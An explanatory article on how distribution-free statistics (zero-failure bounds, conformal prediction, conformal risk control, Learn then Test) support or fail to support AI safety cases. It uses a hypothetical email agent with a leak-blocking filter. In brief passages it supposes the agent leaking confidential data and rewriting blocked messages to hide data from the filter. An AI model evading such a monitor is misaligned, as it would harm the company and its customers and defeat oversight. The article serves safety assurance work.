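# What distribution-free statistics can and cannot certify in an AI safety case

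## What is a safety case, and what is a distribution-free guarantee?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since 2024 AI developers have written them for their most capable models. Distribution-free statistics is a family of methods that use test results to set a limit on how often a system fails, without assumptions about the system's internal workings or the shape of its data's distribution. These methods are relevant to AI safety cases because nobody can yet tell whether a large neural network will behave safely by inspecting it, but anyone with access to it can run it many times and count the failures. How much that count can support a safety case depends mostly on what the resulting limit measures.

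### The parts of a safety case

Many later definitions of a safety case go back to the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, reproduces the standard's requirement that the argument be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and concern a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same definition for AI. Because a safety case is limited to a given application, a sound case for using a chatbot to draft advertisements does not cover using it to advise patients.

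*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the claims, evidence and arguments that a safety case contains. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test log, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim. The top claim is the one somebody has to make a decision on, and the sub-claims are the smaller claims that make it up.

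Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks things up in the company's files, and sends replies. The company worries that the agent will send confidential data, such as a customer list or an unannounced price, to someone who should not have it. So it adds a filter that checks each outgoing message before it reaches the mail server and blocks those that would leak confidential data.

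The top claim of a small safety case could then be that, in the customer service department, at most one in 1,000 of the messages the agent tries to send will leak confidential data. The first sub-claim is that every message passes through the filter, and the evidence for it is the mail server's configuration and a record of failed attempts to get around the filter. The second sub-claim is that at most one message in 1,000 gets through the filter with confidential data in it, and the evidence is a test on several thousand messages. The argument connecting these sub-claims to the top claim is that a leak has to go either around the filter or through it. At 200 messages a day, a rate of one in 1,000 permits a leak every five days. Testing can't determine whether that is acceptable, so the company or its regulator has to decide.

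A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step in the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false. A tester produces a leaked message that went around the filter.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The filter's own developers chose the test messages, and chose easy ones.
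- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The test was sound, but the messages came from the sales department and the agent will work in customer service.

Most serious objections to statistical evidence are undercutting, meaning that the conclusion does not follow even though the count and the arithmetic are right.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until someone has either refuted each defeater that affects it or accepted that defeater as a residual doubt. Every claim above it, up to the top, also counts as unsupported, and any probability attached to these claims is meaningless in the meantime. A "95% confidence" figure for the email filter would therefore be meaningless while a doubt about the choice of test messages stayed open. People who build a case also tend to interpret evidence in its favour, so *Assurance 2.0*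 (2020), a manifesto for a more rigorous style of safety case, asks for a systematic, documented search for defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and severity, with particular care when the people building the case dismiss the doubt.

Safety cases began in the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2024, Clymer and colleagues published an early framework for AI, *Safety Cases*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included them in their plans for high-capability models. Feakins and colleagues criticise the AI versions because they tend to argue at release that tests have found nothing wrong, whereas an aerospace safety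 case starts with the design and continues until decommissioning. Failure counts are this kind of late evidence, so the criticism applies fully to them.

### The filter as a statistical wrapper

Suppose the filter gives each outgoing message a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier leaks, and blocks every message that scores above a threshold. The company cannot see inside the language model that produces the score, but it can choose the threshold by testing the filter on messages it already knows to be leaks or not. A procedure like this is a statistical wrapper, which uses only a finished model's inputs and outputs to bound or limit the error rate. Some wrappers measure the error rate of a filter whose threshold is already fixed, and others choose the threshold to keep the error rate under a target.

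Either way, the company has to define several things before it can report a meaningful number. A *case* is one message that the agent tries to send, together with its recipient. The *tested distribution* is the source of the test cases and how often each kind occurs, for instance everything the agent tried to send during a trial in October. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a message contains information its recipient isn't allowed to have. The *loss* is a number assigned to each case, which is 1 if the filter lets through a message that leaks such information and 0 otherwise. A company could also use a graded loss, so that leaking a whole customer list counts more than leaking one telephone number. The *calibration set* is the set of graded cases from which the wrapper computes its threshold or its bound. The *failure rate* is the probability that a new case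 from the tested distribution has a loss of 1. The share of failures in the calibration set is only an estimate of this rate.

The calibration messages have to be ones that developers didn't use to tune the filter, because the filter will probably do better on messages it was tuned on than on new ones.

A failure rate per message is also easy to confuse with a failure rate per attempted leak. If one message in 200 would leak without the filter, and the filter misses a tenth of those, then one message in 2,000 leaks, so the same filter has a failure rate of 10% per attempted leak and 0.05% per message. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) builds a wrapper for agents that send email and make payments, and reports both kinds of figure. In its tests, attackers had targeted roughly 85% to 94% of the fields that fix where an action goes, such as a recipient, so the two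 figures were close. In an ordinary office they would be far apart. For the email agent, "failure rate" will mean the rate per attempted message.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) built a working system close to this example, turning a general-purpose language model into a filter purely by rewriting its standing instructions. They split their data into three parts, one for writing candidate instructions, one for certifying them and one for a final check. In the task on disclosure of sensitive information, they required with 90% confidence that the filter miss no more than 30% of violations. The instructions selected by their two procedures missed 15% and 22% on the final check, both within the limit, while the unoptimized instructions missed 52%. The selected instructions still let through 96% to 97% of harmless responses.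 However, a filter can hold a valid certificate and miss more than a fifth of the leaks, because the certificate covers only the limit somebody chose. The test data also came from a public collection of examples, which doesn't quite match any company's mail.

### What "distribution-free" covers, and what it still assumes

The best-known method in the family is conformal prediction, which uses the rank of a new case among the calibration cases to guarantee an error rate on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes three properties that set it apart from older statistics. It is *distribution-free* because it doesn't require the data to take a particular form, such as a bell curve or a smooth density. It is *model-agnostic* because it places no conditions on the model either. With a bad model the guarantee still holds but the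 output becomes useless; a poor email filter, for example, may meet its target only by blocking nearly everything. It is *finite-sample* because the guarantee holds for 50 calibration cases as well as for 50,000, whereas much of classical statistics is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity.

A method can be model-agnostic, meaning that it needs no access to a model's internals, without being distribution-free. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes such a method for certifying AI systems. It makes many small random changes to an input, records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer, checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution (transforming them if they do not), and calculates the probability of failure from the normal curve. If the real scores have a fatter tail than the curve, the computed probability will be too low, because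 failures occur in the tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that normality does not hold everywhere, and give language models reading text with typing errors as an example. Counting failures directly avoids this source of error because it does not assume that the scores follow a particular distribution.

A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that the test cases and the future cases both come from it. The term can be misread to mean that the guarantee still holds if the distribution later changes. Formally, the test cases and future cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Suppose the agent wrote 50,000 messages in October and the company grades 3,000 of them, chosen at random. Any of the other 47,000 could just as well have been chosen, so the guarantee covers them. It does not cover December's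 messages, because they were not among those the sample was drawn from.

Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable, but cases drawn from a pile without replacement are exchangeable without being independent. The trouble comes from counting related cases as if they were separate. Rahman and colleagues concede that several fields from a single run of an agent may be correlated, in which case they have learned less than they would have from the same number of independent fields. If the company's 3,000 messages all came from 150 long email threads, it might have learned little more from them than from 150 separate tests.

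A wrapper takes the grades as given, so its bound applies to failures as graded. If the grader recognises only four in five leaks and raises no false alarms, a true leak rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 0.8 in 1,000. A larger calibration set makes the estimate of the graded rate more precise but does not correct the grader's error.

The system must also stay the same after calibration. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications run on models that an outside supplier maintains and can update without notice. If the supplier changes the model behind the email filter, the calibration results no longer apply to the filter in use. If it changes the agent's model, the filter stays the same but receives different messages, so exchangeability no longer holds. Jawad and colleagues accept that a shift in the attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate their certificate. Rahman and colleagues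 use the word "certificate" only where exchangeability holds or after they have recalibrated. Elsewhere, they report only that the observed rate stayed within budget. Safety cases would be easier to read if everyone made this distinction.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

The same test of the email filter might appear in a safety case in support of any of these:

- The filter let no leak through during the test.
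- The failure rate is below *p* on the tested distribution.
- The failure rate is below *p* in use.
- The agent cannot leak confidential data.

Each is stronger than the one before, and the central question about any statistical bound is how far down the list it reaches.

A fairly bad filter can pass a test without any failures. One that leaks exactly one message in 1,000 will get through 1,000 independent tests without a failure about 37% of the time. Over 3,000 tests the chance drops to 5%, so if all 3,000 are clean, the company can put the failure rate on the tested distribution below one in 1,000 "with 95% confidence". This means that a filter with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more would pass so long a test no more than 5% of the time, not that the filter has a 95% chance of being safe. The 95% accounts only for chance in which messages were drawn for the test. *Safety Case Templates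 for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates this kind of doubt, which comes from the statistical technique, from doubt about whether the assumptions are true.

To draw any conclusion about the failure rate in deployment, the company needs a transport assumption, which holds that probabilities measured in tests also bound those in deployment. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* states that there is no mathematical guarantee that a model will do as well in deployment as it did in the lab. Support for the assumption has to come from something other than the failure count, such as how the company drew its sample or continued checks after release.

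Sampling cannot show that a failure is impossible, because a system that fails once in a billion times would pass any test the company could afford. Evidence that the agent's actions are restricted can get closer. If the mail server refuses every outside address, the agent cannot email a customer list to a competitor, whatever the language model does. Rahman and colleagues describe existing security systems that apply hard allow-or-deny rules to an agent's riskier actions, and say these systems offer strong guarantees but no adjustable risk budget. The mail server's guarantee still depends on its software enforcing the rule correctly, and the rule also prevents the agent from answering customers.

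## How are the guarantees derived, and what do they promise?

The company with the email agent can bound the failure rate of a filter whose threshold is already fixed using only the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in a series of independent tests. If it still has to choose the threshold, it needs conformal prediction or a related method. Both approaches give the company a small percentage for its safety case, but these percentages don't all mean the same thing, and a single series of tests with no failures can yield two figures that differ by a factor of three.

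### Measuring a filter whose threshold is fixed

Suppose the filter's true failure rate is *p* and the company tests it on *n* independent messages. Each message passes without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A bad filter can therefore have a clean test by luck, and the company has to decide how much luck it will tolerate. Call this allowance δ. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for *p* gives the zero-failure bound:

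*p* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*)

Any filter with a failure rate higher than the bound would have had less than a δ chance of a clean test. With δ at 5%, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This approximation is slightly too high for short tests (10% instead of the exact 9.5% for 30 messages) and almost exact for long ones. For 99% confidence, the bound is close to 4.6/*n*.

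Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. If all 60 of a surgeon's patients have survived a new operation, the surgeon can be 95% confident only that the death rate is no higher than about 5%.

Many tests do turn up a few failures. For these, Clopper and Pearson published an exact method in 1934. If the test produced *k* failures, the upper bound is the largest *p* at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures is still at least δ. With *k* = 0 this is the zero-failure bound again. For a test of 3,000 messages, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

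| Leaks that got through | Observed rate per 1,000 | Upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.6 |

Three leaks in 3,000 messages is a rate of one in 1,000, but the company could not use that result to support its claim that at most one message in 1,000 gets through with confidential data, because the true rate could easily be twice as high.

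The method works because the bound can fall below the true rate only when the test produces a count so low that the probability of getting that count or a lower one was under δ. Since counts are whole numbers, the real chance of error is usually somewhat less than δ. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. With no failures in *n* tests, the upper limit of that interval is about 3.7/*n*. A safety case needs only an upper limit, so the company can assign the whole 5% to that limit, as long as it states this. The company must also fix the number of tests beforehand, since stopping when the count looks good requires sequential methods instead.

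### Choosing a threshold by rank

Conformal prediction relies on a fact about ranks. If 200 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the last score has a 1/200 chance of holding any given rank, from smallest to largest, whatever distribution the scores come from.

Suppose the company has collected 199 messages that it knows are leaks and wants the filter to miss at most 5% of leaks. It scores all 199 and sets the threshold at the 10th smallest score. The filter will block every message that scores at or above this threshold. It misses a new leak only if the leak scores below the threshold, which puts that score among the 10 lowest of all 200. The probability of that is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only reduce this probability, because the filter blocks a message that scores exactly at the threshold.

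With *n* calibration leaks and a target of α, the company sets the threshold at the score whose rank is (*n* + 1) × α, rounded down. The extra 1 counts the new leak. If the rank rounds down to zero, the company has too few leaks for its target and can only block everything. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 leaks.

Even a filter that gave out scores at random would catch 95% of leaks at this threshold, by blocking about 95% of all mail.

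This version of the method is called split conformal prediction because it splits the data into cases for training the model and separate cases for calibration. It usually produces a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with a program that names the animal in a photograph, and turns its output into a list of names that includes the right one with, say, 90% probability. The list is longer when the program's prediction is less certain. The email filter fits this pattern if each message has two possible labels, "leak" and "harmless", and the filter blocks any message whose list includes "leak".

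Because the company calibrated on leaks alone, the 5% is a miss rate among leaks. Angelopoulos and Bates call this class-conditional calibration, and give the example of a medical test that should be 95% accurate both for patients with cancer and for patients without it. If the company had calibrated on all its messages, it could have met a 5% error target while missing every leak, because only one message in 200 is a leak.

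At that frequency, a 5% miss rate means one failure per 4,000 attempted messages. However, the company would have to grade about 40,000 messages to find 199 leaks. It could invent leaks instead, but then it would need a reason to think the agent's real leaks are exchangeable with them.

The closest published system to this example warns drivers of danger. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows that 30 recorded dangerous situations are enough to tune such a system to a provable 5% miss rate. The rank rule puts the threshold at the least alarming of the 30 scores, and the probability of missing the next dangerous situation is then at most 1/31, or about 3%. The zero-failure bound for a system that catches all 30 is higher, at 9.5%. Both figures are correct, but the 3% figure comes from a weaker kind of guarantee.

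### What "on average" covers

The filter's 5% guarantee averages over two random things: which 199 leaks the company happened to collect, and which leak comes next. Statisticians call it a marginal guarantee, meaning it holds on average over all cases and not for each one.

If 1,000 companies with the same filter and the same kind of mail each collected their own 199 leaks and used them to set a threshold, the average miss rate across the companies would be very close to 5%. But each company has only one threshold, and it doesn't know whether that threshold's long-run miss rate is, say, 3% or 7%.

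Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of these miss rates when no scores are tied. For 199 leaks and a 5% target, it is Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5% and a 95th percentile of about 7.8%. So one company in 20 would have a filter that misses more than about 7.8% of leaks, and 46% would have one that misses more than 5%. In the driver-warning case, the same calculation gives a 21% chance that a system tuned on 30 cases misses more than 5% of dangerous situations. The 95th percentile there is 9.5%, which equals the earlier zero-failure bound.

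More calibration cases narrow the spread in coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 are enough for most purposes. At that size, a method with a 90% target will typically cover between 88% and 92% of cases. A two-point deviation is small relative to a 10% error rate, but it would be 20 times an error rate of one in 1,000.

A company can get a guarantee for the calibration set it has by setting its threshold at a stricter rank. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, used the binomial distribution to derive the condition that rank must meet. Exactly 5% of all leaks score below some cutoff, and the filter misses more than 5% only if its threshold is above that cutoff. If the threshold is the 5th smallest of the 199 calibration scores, this can happen only when at most four calibration leaks score below the cutoff, where about ten would be expected.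 The probability of that is less than 3%. So by moving its threshold from the 10th smallest score to the 5th smallest, the company can claim with 97% confidence that its filter misses at most 5% of leaks. The lower threshold also makes the filter block more harmless mail.

This conversion works for split conformal prediction, but it does not follow from a marginal guarantee alone, which would also permit a procedure that catches every leak with 95% of calibration sets and misses every leak with the other 5%. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, proved that two related methods can come close to this worst case: full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate answer, and the jackknife+, which refits it with one case left out at a time. Both make fuller use of the data than a split does, but without further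 assumptions neither offers any useful guarantee for the data in hand. This is a good reason to prefer the split version in a safety case, even though it sets aside data that could have improved the model.

The marginal guarantee applies to each future leak separately and holds even if the filter's misses are correlated, so failures can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this guarantee is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one dangerous situation, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, which could suffer many failures at once. They found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets. The email company is in the fleet owner's position. If the agent keeps sending the same customer list in a format the filter doesn't recognise, the filter will miss it every time.

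### Pass/fail scores and the binomial bound

Vovk remarked that his condition looks very much like the binomial bound for a fixed predictor. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that treating the two as interchangeable is a mistake, and name three papers on the safety of robots and control systems that made it. In those papers, each simulated run of a system ends safely or unsafely, so the score is effectively 0 or 1, and the researchers wanted to know how often the system is unsafe.

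Their counterexample has only two tests. With suitable settings, the conformal procedure predicts "safe" for the next run if at least one test was safe, and "safe or unsafe" if both were unsafe. Vovk's theorem then guarantees, for example, that with probability at least 81% the prediction will be correct for at least 10% of future runs. If the system is unsafe in 95% of runs, both tests will be unsafe in about 90% of attempts, and the prediction "safe or unsafe" will be correct but useless. In the other 10% of attempts, the procedure predicts "safe", which is correct for only 5% of future runs. The theorem still holds, because the prediction reaches the 10% threshold in about 90% of attempts, more than the guaranteed 81%. But anyone who took the prediction "safe" to mean that the system is unsafe less than 90% of the time would be wrong every time.

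Despite the mistake, a company that fixed its limit in advance could still use the procedure as a pass/fail test, because a system worse than the limit would rarely get the prediction "safe". In the example, it does so 10% of the time, within the allowed 19%. The theorem doesn't allow choosing the limit after seeing the results, which Coppola and Mazo say one of the papers did. The Clopper–Pearson bound does allow this, because it assigns a limit to every possible count before the test and the confidence level applies to the whole rule. The two methods can give the same number. For one unsafe run out of two, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 81% confidence is also 90%, so some figures obtained by the faulty argument may be right. A safety case that counts passes and failures of a fixed system should still cite the Clopper–Pearson bound, because a reviewer who finds the other argument invalid has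 no reason to accept its figure.

### Losses of different sizes

A miss rate counts every leak equally, so it is no use to a company that has chosen a graded loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to any loss that has a maximum, *B*, and never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. The company computes the average loss on its *n* calibration cases at each possible threshold and picks the least strict threshold for which

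(*n* × average loss + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the company could also see the loss on the next message. It could then choose the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 messages was at most α. Under exchangeability, the next message is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss would be that average. The company can't see the next loss, so the rule uses the worst value, *B*, instead. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

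Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 to a leaked customer list, 0.1 to a leaked telephone number and 0 to everything else. It has 999 graded messages and wants an expected loss of at most 0.002 per message. Under the rule, it can loosen the filter until the losses add up to 1, which might be one customer list or ten telephone numbers. With a target of 0.001, it could tolerate no loss. With fewer than 999 messages, it could meet the 0.001 target only by blocking everything. If the loss only counts misses, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With 199 leaks and a 5% target, it permits nine misses, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%, so the threshold is the 10th smallest score.

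In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned software that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The rule is therefore only slightly stricter than the target requires, but a mean that close to the target also implies that many splits exceeded it.

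The guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent rewrites and resends any message the filter blocks, and its second attempts hide confidential data from the filter better than its first. Blocking more messages could then cause more leaks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They replace each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at that threshold or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can make the filter very strict.

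Two papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps and shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that adding one more case to the calibration set would hardly change the result. A loss that falls steadily as the threshold tightens is one way to get stability, but there are others. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the rule still works well when the company chooses from a limited list of thresholds and has many calibration cases for each one. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows that the standard rule is stricter than it has to be in some cases, and constructs an improved version that still assumes only exchangeability.

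### Adding a confidence level

Conformal risk control limits the average risk over calibration sets, so it shares the weakness of the 5% miss rate. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the risk of the threshold that the company actually chooses. The company sets a limit α on the risk and an allowance δ for an unlucky calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, every threshold that the procedure approves has a risk of at most α. The certificate that Jawad and colleagues obtained for their language-model filter, at most 30% of violations missed with 90% confidence, has this form.

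For each candidate threshold, the procedure starts from the hypothesis that the threshold's risk is above α. It then computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing results at least as good as those observed if the risk were exactly α. A small p-value is a reason to approve the threshold. But with many candidates, some bad ones will look good by luck, so the procedure has to correct for the number of candidates tested.

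Suppose the company has 3,000 graded messages, wants a failure rate of at most one in 500 with 95% confidence, and is considering 20 thresholds. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the remaining 5% by 20, so the company approves only thresholds with a p-value of 0.25% or less. A filter with a failure rate of exactly one in 500 would have no failures in 3,000 messages just under 0.25% of the time, so a threshold qualifies only if it had no failures.

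The other approach is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first one that fails its test. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can't approve any bad threshold without approving the first bad one in the sequence. A threshold with one failure has a p-value of 1.7% and passes, while one with two failures has a p-value of 6.2% and ends the search. The company gets a less strict filter from the same data because it chose a sensible order before looking at them.

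Learn then Test doesn't require the loss to fall as the threshold tightens, and it can handle several settings or several kinds of loss at once. But it assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability. It returns no threshold if none passes its test.

The correction matters most when developers try many versions of a filter. Suppose they write 20 sets of instructions, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and test each on 999 messages. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 64%. A developer who reports only that version, with a zero-failure bound of 0.3% at "95% confidence", overstates the confidence level.

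### Two figures from 999 clean messages

Suppose the company uses 999 graded messages to find the loosest threshold at which no leak gets through. Conformal risk control bounds the expected failure rate at 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The zero-failure bound limits the failure rate to 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

If the company repeated the exercise with fresh messages, it would get a different threshold and a different true failure rate each time. As long as leaks are not extremely rare, these rates roughly follow a Beta(1, 999) distribution. The two figures are its mean, 0.1%, and its 95th percentile, 0.3%. The true rate would be above 0.1% in about 37% of repetitions. A safety case for one particular filter should therefore use 0.3%, or state that 0.1% is an average over the filters the company might have ended up with.

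The 0.1% is an average over the thresholds the rule could have chosen, so it also depends on the rule having chosen the threshold. If somebody fixed the threshold beforehand, the filter has a single failure rate, and only the zero-failure bound applies after a clean test.

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, ICML 2025) makes this its main criticism of conformal methods. It quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut wants to know how likely his own ship is to last the journey, and is not reassured by a statement about the average life of an imaginary population of ships.

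Snell and Griffiths keep the conformal calculation but use more than its average. They sort the calibration losses from smallest to largest. Each loss sits at an unknown percentile of the true loss distribution, and these percentiles divide the range from 0% to 100% into *n* + 1 gaps. If the draws are independent, every way of dividing the range is equally likely, whatever the losses look like, so the gap sizes follow a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. Snell and Griffiths then assume the worst within each gap, counting any loss between two observed values as the larger of the two and any loss beyond the largest as *B*. Multiplying each gap by its worst loss and adding the results gives a random quantity, L⁺, which is a pessimistic version of the expected loss. "Quadrature" in the title is an old word for computing an area, and the expected loss is the area under the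 curve of loss plotted against percentile, which these pieces approximate.

The average of L⁺ is (*n* × average loss + *B*)/(*n* + 1), the quantity used in conformal risk control. Snell and Griffiths suggest choosing the threshold so that L⁺ stays within the target with 95% probability. With 999 clean messages, only the last gap contributes, so L⁺ follows the Beta(1, 999) distribution and its 95% limit is 0.3%.

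On simulated data with only ten calibration cases, conformal risk control exceeded the target in 20.92% of 10,000 trials, and the new rule did so in 0.11%. But the new rule was far stricter than necessary, with an average risk of 0.18 against a target of 0.4. A test on labelled photographs with 1,000 calibration cases is more informative. Conformal risk control exceeded the target in 43.76% of trials and the new rule in 5.11%, close to the intended 5%, while the average list grew only from 2.93 to 3.04 labels. An older method that also attaches a confidence level never exceeded the target, but its lists averaged 3.57 labels. With enough data, then, a guarantee for the calibration set in hand can require little extra caution.

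It is less clear that the result is Bayesian. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the evidence. Snell and Griffiths say their bound holds for any prior consistent with the calibration data. But they treat all divisions into gaps as equally likely even after seeing the losses, which somebody with a strong prior would not accept. An engineer might be 99% sure that a filter fails on one message in ten and give the other 1% to its never failing. After 30 clean messages, she should still be about 81% sure that it fails on one in ten. The L⁺ calculation would put 95% probability on a failure rate below 9.5%. Her prior may be unreasonable, but the bound doesn't hold for it. The method is best understood as a good way to calculate a limit for the data in hand, and it still assumes independent draws and a known maximum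 loss.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) take the more traditional Bayesian view that people should put what they know into the prior. Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers when there are no failures. After 999 clean tests, one common choice (all failure rates equally likely) gives an average failure rate of about 0.1%, and another, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. They also warn that using upper bounds in later decisions can lead to bad choices. Suppose an old filter failed 20 times in 10,000 tests and a new one had no failures in 300. Their upper bounds are about 0.3% and 1%, so a company that compared only the bounds would keep the old filter, even if everything it knows about the new design suggests that it is better. The objection to priors in a safety case is that they usually come from the developer,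 who wants the case to succeed. A bound that ignores background knowledge wastes information, but a regulator can check it without trusting anyone's opinion of the filter.

### Common misreadings

A statement such as "the filter misses at most 5% of leaks" limits the share of leaks that get through, but it is easily misread as a limit on the share of messages getting through that are leaks. If one message in 200 is a leak, and the filter misses 5% of leaks and blocks 4% of harmless messages, then about one in 3,800 of the messages that get through is a leak, compared with about one in nine of the blocked messages. Both figures depend on how common leaks are, which the calibration on 199 leaks didn't measure.

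The 5% also does not apply to any particular message. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, the statistics blogger Jessica criticises a medical commentary for presenting conformal prediction as a source of personalised uncertainty for each patient. The method uses information about the patient to produce its list of possible diagnoses, which probably explains the confusion, but its error rate is an average over patients. Similarly, a leak disguised as a recipe might have a 90% chance of getting past the filter while the average stays at 5%.

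The email filter's score reflects only how much a message looks like a leak to the underlying model, so a completely new kind of leak can get a low score and go through. The score therefore can't be relied on to detect that conditions have changed, although Jessica also finds papers that describe the conformal score as a measure of how strange a new case is. Some extensions keep a guarantee under certain kinds of change, but their users have to specify which changes to cover.

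She also sees the opposite error in sceptics who dismiss the whole family of methods because the simplest version guarantees only an average. Calibrating on leaks alone gives a guarantee for leaks, and choosing a stricter rank gives one for the particular calibration set being used. A reviewer who reads "95%" in a safety case therefore has to find out what it is 95% of. It could be the share of leaks the filter catches, or the share of calibration sets for which the company's claim about its filter would be true.

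## How low a failure rate can testing show?

The zero-failure bound is about 3/*n*, so a company needs about 3/*p* tests with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*. The table applies this to the email agent at 200 messages a day and assumes that one person grades one message a minute for 1,800 hours a year.

| Failure rate to show | Clean tests needed | Time for the agent to write them | Time to grade them |
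|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 41 years | 28 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 41,000 years | 28,000 working years |

The company could shorten these times by running the agent in many offices at once and grading the results with a program. But a program that raises a false alarm on one harmless message in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 messages in a test of 3 million, and a person would have to check them all before anyone could call the test clean. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that the same limit applies to ordinary software.

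A filter also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/*p* tests without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the target. A company can make a good filter more likely to pass by deciding in advance to allow one failure. This raises the number of tests needed to about 4.7/*p*, but a filter with a failure rate 13 times lower than the target will then pass 95% of the time.

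### Small rates at a large scale

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one user in a million encountered a failure each week, there would be 1,200 failures a week. To show that the expected number is below one a week, OpenAI would need about 3.6 billion failure-free tests, each covering one user's activity for a week. In general, showing that a system will fail less than once on average in *N* uses takes about 3*N* failure-free tests.

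Tests before release are usually far smaller than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even a high score can mean many failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which avoided violations 99.9441% of the time on internal safety benchmarks. That rate still leaves more than 500 failures per million queries.

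More realistic tests do not remove the limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using realistic conversations to preview how a candidate model will behave. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) notes that this method also loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

### When one failure can cost any amount

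The expected harm per message is the failure rate multiplied by the average harm of a failure, and a test with no failures gives no information about that average.

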